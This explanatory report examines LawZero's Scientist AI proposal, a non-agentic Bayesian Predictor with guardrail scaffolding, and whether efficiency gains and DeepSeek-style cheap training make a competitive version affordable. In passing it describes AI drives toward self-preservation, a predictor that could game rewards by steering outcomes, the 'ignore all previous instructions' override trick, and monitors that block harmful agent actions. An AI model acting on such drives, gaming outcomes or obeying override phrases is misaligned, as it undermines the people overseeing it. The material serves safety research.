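# Whether efficiency gains and open weights reduce the budget needed for competitive scientist AI

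## What is scientist AI, and how much money does it have?

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, published the proposal with colleagues in February 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. He offers it as a safer path than agentic systems, which pursue goals by taking actions over many steps, such as writing a program, running it, reading the error and trying again. The leading developers of agentic systems spend many billions of dollars. LawZero started with about US$30 million, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million more.

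Those sums are far apart, but they may not have to buy the same thing. How much LawZero needs depends on what people want scientist AI to do and how much of the work others have already paid for.

### The design

Most of today's AI assistants begin as language models. A company trains a neural network to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly. This second stage can encourage flattery, and according to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it may also give the model goals that nobody intended, which LawZero calls implicit agency. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) identifies a danger in the word-prediction stage too, because a network that learns to imitate human writing may also learn human drives, such as self-preservation.

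The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and any context the user supplies, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, the Predictor is given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of text. It can estimate how likely each word is to follow "It will rain in Montreal on", and those probabilities reflect what people tend to write, whether or not it is true.

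The number the Predictor aims at has an exact definition. Take a prior P₀, which is a set of probabilities held before seeing any data, and update it by the rules of probability on a dataset Dₙ of n observations. The result is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

or what a reasoner who started from that prior should believe about statement y in context x after seeing all the data. Nobody can compute this exactly for statements about the world at large, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network whose output Q(y | x) comes close. They call such a Predictor honest in a limited sense. Its answers depend on the prior, the model and the data, and on nothing it stands to gain. They can still be wrong, if the data are thin or the prior is bad, or if there was too little computing power to get near the posterior.

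The training data need a step that language models do without, which Bengio's group calls contextualization. The text has to be rewritten so that "someone claimed X" looks different from "X is true". Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results go in as facts, and everything else goes in as a record of who said what, where and when. A thermometer reading from Montreal would enter as a fact, while a forecaster's remark that January will be wet would enter as the fact that the forecaster said so on a particular date. The Predictor then has to weigh that claim against the other evidence to judge whether January will be wet.

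The labels are meant to improve both accuracy and safety. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has found that training an AI on text that mentions bad behavior makes it more likely to repeat that behavior. LawZero expects the labels to lead the Predictor to treat a threat or a lie in its data as something a person wrote, to be explained like any other event. It expects the Predictor to treat a user's message saying "ignore all previous instructions", a well-known trick for getting around a chatbot's rules, in the same way. Because the Predictor has not been trained to follow instructions, LawZero expects the trick to lose most of its effect.

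So far contextualization exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. The budget therefore needs a separate item for inventing the procedure and running it over the training text.

Training must also never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. The player could make the forecast correct by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose. Rewarding a Predictor for forecasts about a world it could influence would create the same incentive. LawZero's scheme therefore scores each answer only on how well it fits a fixed dataset, so the answer's effects cannot feed back into training. The Predictor can still forecast those effects when someone asks about them. But the rule excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about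 some state of the world, a method AI companies rely on to make their agents good at their tasks.

Some questions are too hard for a single pass through a neural network. For these the design adds the Explainer, a second trained component that proposes intermediate hypotheses. The Predictor judges how likely each hypothesis is and averages its answer over them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Explainer responds to the Montreal query with the hypothesis that the temperature will be above freezing that day. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.2. It puts the chance of rain at 0.21 if the hypothesis is true and at 0.01 if it is false. Then the probability of rain is

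0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.05.

In practice, the Predictor would average over a small sample of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence than a first impression. The user can also read the hypotheses as an explanation of the answer. The hypotheses require extra computation, so a hard question costs more to answer than an easy one.

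Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, controls which of the Predictor's answers reach the user by querying the Predictor further. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether a certain set of steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the user sees the answer and if the user sees nothing. LawZero supposes 30% with release and gives no figure without it. If the probability without release were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm about 42 times, from 1:99 to 3:7. The scaffold would return "no prediction" instead of the 55% estimate.

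Bengio and colleagues prove that, under a set of assumptions, training of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Roughly, a Predictor could do serious harm despite such a check only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in the training pushes it towards that pattern. LawZero grants that the assumptions would benefit from empirical tests. For budgets, the theorem's limits matter more than its content. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute, and it does not show that the Predictor will perform well. Competitive accuracy rests on separate premises, so a poorly funded laboratory could, in principle, follow the whole method and end up with a Predictor that is honest and harmless but of little use.

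### Three roles with three budgets

How capable the Predictor has to be depends on its use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names three uses: a tool to speed up human science, a guardrail on unsafe agents, and a research tool for building still smarter AI more safely. The third would probably require a very capable system, but it would be used by AI researchers rather than the public. The paper does not list replacing agents in general use, although it presents its proposal as an alternative to the industry's current path and asks developers and policymakers to favor it. Budget estimates should therefore distinguish between a guardrail, a scientific instrument and a full replacement for agents.

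As a guardrail, scientist AI would monitor an AI agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the probability is above a set threshold. The Predictor would need to understand the agent's code and plans well enough to identify what could go wrong, but it would not need to be able to produce them itself. It would also have to work quickly and cheaply, because an agent may take thousands of actions in a day. The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025) described a guardrail for agents as LawZero's initial work.

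A tool for science would help researchers weigh hypotheses and choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without a goal-seeking agent, and they highlight healthcare as a field with much to gain. LawZero (2025) has also mentioned drug discovery. A tool limited to one field could need only a small dataset and training run, but building one that covers all of science would be much closer to building a general model.

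A full replacement would have to win over people who now use agents to get work done. A Predictor by itself only answers questions, so someone would have to wrap it in code that uses its predictions to choose actions, which the safety argument permits. The combination would have to be nearly as good as the agents on sale at the time. This is the hardest of the three roles to fill, and it gets harder each time a company releases a better agent.

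### How to count compute and cost

A frontier model is a general model among the most capable in existence at a given date, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago is no longer there. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and train further. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Large models have many billions of them.

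The usual measure of training effort is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication or one addition. For language models of the standard design there is a handy rule:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. The six comes from simple counting. When the network reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active parameters count.

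By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 4.4 million chip-hours. At US$2 per chip-hour, the training costs a little under US$9 million. The speed and price are round numbers for illustration. At the same speed and price, training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would cost almost US$900 million.

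If LawZero instead started from an open-weight model of the original size and trained it on only 150 billion further tokens, this continued training would cost about US$90,000 at the same prices. The budget needed for scientist AI depends almost entirely on which of these calculations its training resembles. The rule may also need changing for a Predictor, because its training objective could require more compute per token than next-word prediction.

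All three bills are for a final training run, the single run that produces a released model. They exclude the experiments developers used to plan that run, failed runs, salaries, data and the cost of serving users. A laboratory with a new method spends more on these than one that follows a published recipe, because it cannot look up the settings that work. A model can therefore be expensive to develop even if its final run is cheap.

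### LawZero's money and staff

LawZero launched on 3 June 2025 with about US$30 million in donations. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) lists among the donors Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy associated with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The laboratory had 15 staff, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. That is US$20 million a year, or US$1.3 million per employee, though the figure per employee was presumably lower in practice because LawZero planned to hire. This budget left little money for large training runs. The 70-billion-parameter example above would have used more than five months of it.

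Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero's total funding had passed US$35 million by late August 2025. The new money included a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

Public money took longer to arrive. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) tied the declaration to the aim of "secure, resilient and sovereign" AI. LawZero was talking to the Canadian government by then or soon afterwards. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that Ottawa would support LawZero, which could not yet say how much money it was seeking.

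On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. LawZero did not disclose the size of the donation, so outsiders cannot convert it into FLOP or dollars. It described access to high-performance computing as essential for training and evaluating the core components of scientist AI at scale, which suggests that it thinks the project needs large amounts of compute as well as good algorithms.

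Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero on 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN AI conference in Montreal. At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, that is about US$216 million, roughly six times the total LawZero had reported raising as of a year earlier. The timing was good, since the 18 months from the launch would have ended in December 2026.

LawZero (2026) described the funding as a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the figure is a maximum, not money already in hand. The pace of payment matters as much as the total. Spread evenly over five years, the full sum would be about US$43 million a year, only about twice the spending rate Bengio described at the launch. Over two years, it would be US$108 million a year, and LawZero could attempt much larger training runs.

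The money will pay for more than training. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported that it will enlarge the international research team and fund high-capacity computing infrastructure, part of it in Canada with the Canadian firms Hypertec and 5C. LawZero also plans an office in Berlin. Fortin lists the hoped-for uses of scientist AI as a guardrail for other advanced models, scientific discovery and a better understanding of the risks of AI, but does not list competing with commercial agents for their users.

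### The dispute over the budget

One view is that this money can be enough, because LawZero does not have to repeat what the leading companies have done. The cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability falls as chips improve and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. LawZero may also be able to skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model that already has a broad knowledge of language, science and computer code, and teaching it to give calibrated probabilities. If even that is too expensive, it can pick a narrow field with good data, such as predicting how molecules behave, where a model can do without most general abilities. Bengio and colleagues mention narrow knowledge as one way to make an AI safer. On this view, companies spend their billions largely on being first, on serving huge numbers of users and on abilities that scientist AI does not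 need. LawZero needs only enough to show that the method works, and if it does, richer backers can pay to scale it up.

The opposing view is that only a general model at the frontier could persuade people to stop using agents. Companies and individuals pick the AI that gets the most done, so if the safest system is clearly weaker, they will keep using agents and the danger will remain. Cheaper training does not help LawZero much, because the leading companies get the same savings and can put them into larger runs, leaving LawZero no closer to the frontier. Open-weight models are trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, which Bengio's group blames for implicit agency, and a short period of further training might not remove that agency. Narrow models would be useful to some scientists, but a model that knows only chemistry cannot judge an agent that is moving money or rewriting a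 company's software.

The design partly supports this second view. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the network closer to it. If they are right, a small budget would make LawZero's Predictor less safe as well as less accurate, and safety is the reason for the project. It is hard to say how much less safe without knowing how quickly the Predictor improves with compute.

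The two camps are often talking about different roles. One can consistently think that US$200 million could pay for a useful scientific instrument but not come close to paying for a replacement for agents. The guardrail role is harder to settle. A guardrail doesn't need to win users from other systems, which supports the case for a modest budget, but it has to keep up with the agents it checks, which are frontier models. Here the camps disagree about facts, namely how far a checker can lag behind the system it checks and whether falling prices let a latecomer stay within that distance.

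## What did DeepSeek's low-cost models cost in full?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, reported in December 2024 that training its open-weight language model V3 cost US$5.6 million. This figure is the best-known evidence that a small budget can buy a strong model. It is correct as the price of the final training run, with the chips charged at market rent, but it is not the total DeepSeek spent to create V3 or the amount a newcomer starting from nothing would have needed. DeepSeek never claimed it was either.

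### How DeepSeek arrived at US$5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The main stage, in which the network learned to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000, and turning it into an assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of US$2 an hour:

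2,788,000 × US$2 = US$5.576 million.

DeepSeek noted alongside this sum that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see whether that part helps. The sum also doesn't include salaries or the cost of collecting data.

Outsiders can check whether the chip-hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

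6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of V3's main training stage, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) take the H800's top speed to be 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. V3's chips therefore ran at 35% of their 16-bit top speed, or 23% of their 8-bit top speed. Both figures fall within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for runs of this kind, so DeepSeek's efficiency was good but gives no reason to suspect unreported chip-hours.

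### Where the savings came from

The largest saving comes from using only some of the model's parameters for each token. Most layers of V3 contain a mixture of experts, which is a set of 256 small sub-networks called experts. A small trained component called a router picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert runs every time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the rule above, a model that used all 671 billion would have needed 18 times as much compute. The real saving is smaller, because a mixture of experts is usually weaker than a full network with the same total number of parameters.

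Routers also tend to send too many tokens to the same few experts, so the chips holding those experts fall behind while the rest sit idle. DeepSeek addressed this by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raising the scores of underused ones.

V3 also uses less memory. To write a new token, a language model refers back to all the earlier ones, and it keeps a set of numbers in the chip's memory for each of them. V3 compresses these to 576 numbers for each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that makes about 70 kilobytes per token, which is as little as a seventh of what competing models need, as TechNode (2025) reported. A document of 100,000 tokens then takes up 7 gigabytes instead of as much as 49. This does little for the main training stage, but it helps when the model writes a lot of text, both in serving users and during reinforcement learning.

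DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the space, and the chip multiplies them faster. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so small numbers can round to zero and large ones can exceed the format's maximum. To avoid this, DeepSeek split each table of numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scale, much as one might record some lengths in millimeters and others in kilometers. It also added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the network in longer formats. In trial runs on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

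The last saving came from reducing the time chips spent waiting for data. V3's experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. On the H800, which has slow links, this travel took about as long as the computation. If each takes one second, a chip that does them in turn takes two seconds per batch, while a chip that computes on one batch as another is in transit takes little more than one. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that the two overlap nearly all the time. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines to reduce traffic.

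DeepSeek published all of these methods, so another laboratory can copy them without paying for the research behind them. However, getting 8-bit training to run reliably on a different cluster still takes skilled engineers.

### R1 and the US$294,000

A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 did about as well on mathematics as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. Its reported training cost was even lower than V3's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the company revised for publication in Nature, puts it at US$294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at the same rent of US$2 per hour.

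About two-thirds of that went on R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program checked the answers, comparing mathematical results with the known solution and running computer code against tests. The training then made the better answers in each group of 16 more likely. An answer's weight in this update is its advantage,

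A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r is the answer's reward. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An older method trains a second network to estimate how good each answer is likely to be, and comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

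R1 was cheap to train because it started from the trained weights of V3, which already had most of the ability. Its US$294,000 comes on top of V3's US$5.6 million and adds only about 5%. The smaller figure also omits earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. Yet people often treat it as the price of the whole model. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's finances, contrasts R1's US$294,000 with its ability to rival the top closed models but does not mention V3's cost.

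R1 is encouraging for LawZero because it shows what continued training can add to a finished model for little money. But LawZero may not be able to use R1's method, because scientist AI's design excludes much of the reinforcement learning that agents receive.

### The spending outside the final run

DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and used hardware the fund had been buying for years rather than renting chips at US$2 an hour. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview in the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, suggests that the fund was an unusually rich parent for a start-up. According to the interview, its first cluster cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 chips, and its second cost 1 billion yuan, roughly US$140 million, and held about 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, dates the purchase of the A100s to 2021, before the US restricted such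 exports.

How much hardware DeepSeek had by the time of V3 is disputed. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, guessed that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. At an illustrative US$25,000 each, 50,000 chips would have cost US$1.25 billion, more than 200 times the famous figure. But a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors, leaked in July 2026, points to far fewer. Saleem (2026), in *DeepSeek CEO Believes NVIDIA Is Now "Digging Its Own Grave"*, quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is hard to reconcile with 50,000 chips in the winter of 2024–25, even if many of them were weaker or belonged to the hedge fund.

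In a July report carried by Fortune (2026), Bloomberg said it had not verified the transcript. But it also reported that DeepSeek had suspended a new funding round partly because Liang was frustrated at seeing accounts of the meeting online, so at least some of the transcript is probably genuine.

Staff were another cost. About 200 people are listed as contributors to V3, and at an illustrative US$100,000 each, a year of their work would cost US$20 million, more than three times as much as the final run. Serving the model adds a continuing expense. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that access to R1 brought in US$562,027 on an average day, with a profit of 545% over cost. That implies a cost of about US$87,000 a day, so about every nine weeks the company would spend as much on answering queries as it did on V3's final run.

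Spending on experiments is the hardest part to estimate from outside, but figures for other companies can help. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending starting from press reports of documents shown to investors, which put US$3 billion under training compute. Epoch AI estimated another US$2 billion for research compute. It then estimated the cost of each released model's final run. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of them, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges give 86 million chip-hours, about 31 times V3's total.

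Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column below shows the result of multiplying out their estimates.

| Developer and period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | US$5 billion | 9.6% | about US$480 million |
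| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | US$216 million | 12.3% | about US$27 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | US$141 million | 22.6% | about US$32 million |

All three companies spent at least three-quarters of the money on small-scale tests, synthetic training data and models that were never released, rather than on the runs that produced released models. The shares of computation could differ from these shares of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully planned final run. The estimates are also rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, and without that model the share spent on runs that produced released models drops to about 12%.

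If DeepSeek's spending divided up in the same way, a final run of US$5.6 million would imply between US$25 million and US$58 million of compute in total. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because DeepSeek also released other models in those years. It is still a much better guide than US$5.6 million to what a laboratory should budget for developing such a model, and it excludes salaries. Z.ai may be the most sobering case for LawZero, because it spent US$216 million on research compute in one year, equal to the maximum value of the entire Canadian and German commitment to LawZero.

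### Why a follower needs fewer experiments

Experiments are expensive mainly because most ideas fail. Suppose a frontier company has eight plausible ways to improve its next model, and testing each at a convincing scale costs US$5 million. If two work, the company has spent US$40 million to find them. A competitor that reads about them afterwards can test only those two for US$10 million, or less if it trusts the published results.

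Developers also learn rivals' ideas in other ways. Denain and Wu mention rumors and reverse engineering of a rival's model. Just knowing that something is possible can save a follower from spending money on other routes. A follower can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

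We would therefore expect followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs, because they have less to find out. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, cannot settle the matter, which seems right. The argument from failed experiments is persuasive on its own, but nobody has yet measured the saving.

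LawZero can adopt DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts architecture and its way of scheduling chips. But it will have to pay for its own failed attempts at contextualization and at training the Predictor, because there is no published method for either.

### Low-cost developers in 2026

V3 and R1 are now two generations old. On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes. According to *DeepSeek V4*, the company's technical report, the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token, and the smaller has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training the larger model took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times as much as V3. At V3's cost per operation, its main training stage would cost about US$15 million.

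The article in 虎嗅网 gives a very different figure, more than US$500 million for a single round of training V4, and cites no source. At US$2 an hour, that would buy 250 million chip-hours, about 90 times what V3 used, although the main stage of V4's training needed about three times as much computation as V3's. The later stages of training have grown since V3, and DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's chips, which can't have been cheap. Those costs might explain part of the difference, but more likely the US$500 million includes the purchase of chips or is wrong.

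It is unclear which chips trained V4. When the model was released, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend processors, and Tom's Hardware concluded that V4 had not needed Nvidia chips at all. But training has several stages, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* pointed out, and Huawei did not specify which of them ran on Ascend. Then in November Will DePue published a forensic study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A network begins training from random-looking numbers, and faint traces of them survive in the finished weights. DePue reconstructed these traces for the smaller V4 and for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and could reproduce them on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bans companies from exporting to China. This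 shows that the starting numbers were generated on Blackwell chips, and makes it likely, though not certain, that the rest of the training ran on them too. ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked transcript also supports this, since Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

All this makes a rental price of US$2 a doubtful guide to what DeepSeek pays. When a company can hardly get chips, the cost of using them is what they could have earned in other uses. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, reported DeepSeek's own figures for its V4.1 Flash model in December. At off-peak prices and 80% load, each Ascend chip brought in 117.9 yuan (about US$16) an hour from users, and each chip of a competing make, probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, brought in 318.1 yuan (about US$44). These chips are newer than the H800, and revenue is not profit, but every hour of training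 on them means giving up that much income.

DeepSeek still leads on how cheap its models are to use. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported in August that the smaller V4 cost less than a hundredth as much to run on benchmark tests as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That figure reveals little about what the model cost to make. Running costs would matter more for a guardrail, which has to be cheap to run.

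DeepSeek has given two estimates of how far it trails the best models. Publicly, it placed V4 three to six months behind the leading closed models, Tom's Hardware reported. It told investors that the gap was 12 to 18 months and that three to six months was its goal, according to the leaked minutes in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. If the minutes are genuine, the longer estimate deserves more weight, because a founder who is raising money has an incentive to make the gap look small. DeepSeek also said, according to the minutes, that it got comparable results with about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. That claim and the longer estimate could both be true if "comparable" means comparable to what the leaders had a year or more earlier.

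Part of the gap comes from data, and chips alone will not close it. In a transcript translated by Momentum Works, Liang says that high-quality labeled data costs as much in China as in the US, and that DeepSeek cannot pay for it on the American scale. Half of its core researchers were labeling data themselves, work that a count of chip-hours would not include. Liang also thought that more money would not speed up the labeling much, because it takes time.

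In the transcript, Liang put the largest American models at around 800 billion active parameters, 16 times as many as the larger V4 model. Saleem quotes him as saying that training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, "just training - not counting research". Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips. According to Yicai Global, DeepSeek could not have afforded such a model even if it had spent all of its new funding on compute. The funding round that closed in June had raised US$7 billion.

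That seems odd given the rental arithmetic. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on as many tokens as V4 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost only US$250 million at V3's cost per operation. One reason for the difference may be that American companies train on far more data than this assumes. Another is that rent covers only the hours of the run, whereas DeepSeek would have to buy tens of thousands of chips, at the prices that export controls impose, and house them. LawZero could rent instead, since a Canadian laboratory can legally rent Nvidia's chips, but it would still need to find a provider with that many available.

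The leading companies have meanwhile raised their own spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to grow from about US$5 billion in 2024 to US$9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's commitments for all compute in 2026 stood at about US$50 billion, according to Epoch AI's data on who uses AI chips. In response, DeepSeek has stopped operating on a low budget. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the company raised nearly US$16 billion more in October 2026, from investors that included Chinese state institutions. The June and October rounds together come to about a hundred times the most that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

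## Do efficiency gains lower the cost of leading, or only of catching up?

Efficiency gains make it much cheaper to match what the leading companies could do a year or two ago, but not to lead, because the leaders put the same gains into larger training runs and get better models. For example, DeepSeek used efficient methods to train V3 for a few million dollars, but less than two years later it was raising billions to keep up.

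LawZero has far less money than DeepSeek. The faster efficiency improves, the sooner a given capability would come within LawZero's budget. Published estimates of the rate of improvement range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### How to measure an efficiency gain

If an old training method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. A developer can use the new method to reach the old score with a quarter of the compute, or use the full 10²⁴ FLOP to get the score that the old method would have reached with 4 × 10²⁴. If such gains combine to a factor of 3 each year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two.

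The simplest way to estimate the yearly factor is what Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph". An analyst picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the compute falls over time. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, so a line may have only a handful of points. A statistical model can use data from all the available models, but the analyst has to assume how compute, date and performance are related. Experiments need fewer assumptions, since a researcher can train models with old and new methods and compare them directly. But they are expensive, so researchers run them on models far smaller than commercial ones.

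Better training data also lowers the compute needed for a given score. Estimates from released models can't separate this effect from that of better algorithms, so the usual figures for algorithmic efficiency include both.

### What released models suggest

The best-known figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. People usually round it to 3×. Research on image classifiers had found a similar rate, a halving every nine months.

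The figure covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the kind of reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. It is also less certain than it looks, because the interval widens to between 1.5× and 64× with updated data. The statistical model is built on the plainly false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI, whose researchers worked on the study, takes seriously Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. But Whitfill's own estimate, made with two colleagues, was also 3× a year.

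An analysis from December 2025 fitted trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025 and found much faster progress. The median across capability levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Unlike the work of Ho and colleagues, the analysis captured some of the gains from training after the text-prediction stage. Epoch AI reports the analyst's best guess as 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

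Epoch AI's main criticism is that the lines rest on too few models. One capability level gave a rate of 30,000× a year. A line that starts with an inefficient model can also exaggerate the rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million×, in a year. Grok 4 probably just used a lot of compute for what it could do.

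Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain AI, still cited 3× to 60× in August. In February, Epoch AI's best guess was 10× a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, though it admitted that the evidence was shoddy. In one fairly clean comparison it cited, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

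These estimates partly measure different things. The 3× figure is how much better developers became at training a model on text. The 16× to 60× figures are how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match an existing score by any means, including learning from the models that reached it first. For a follower such as LawZero, the second rate is the relevant one, but only if it can use the same methods.

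### Why large runs gain more

Even 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how model designs have changed. The designs of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 are not that different, but the models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the slower rate, which compounds to a 22,000× efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model and replaced components such as the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, with older versions. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than 2×. Together with the change of architecture, they gave a gain of 7.9×, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×. Adding other studies' estimates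 for better data, mixtures of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to 76×, still far below 22,000×.

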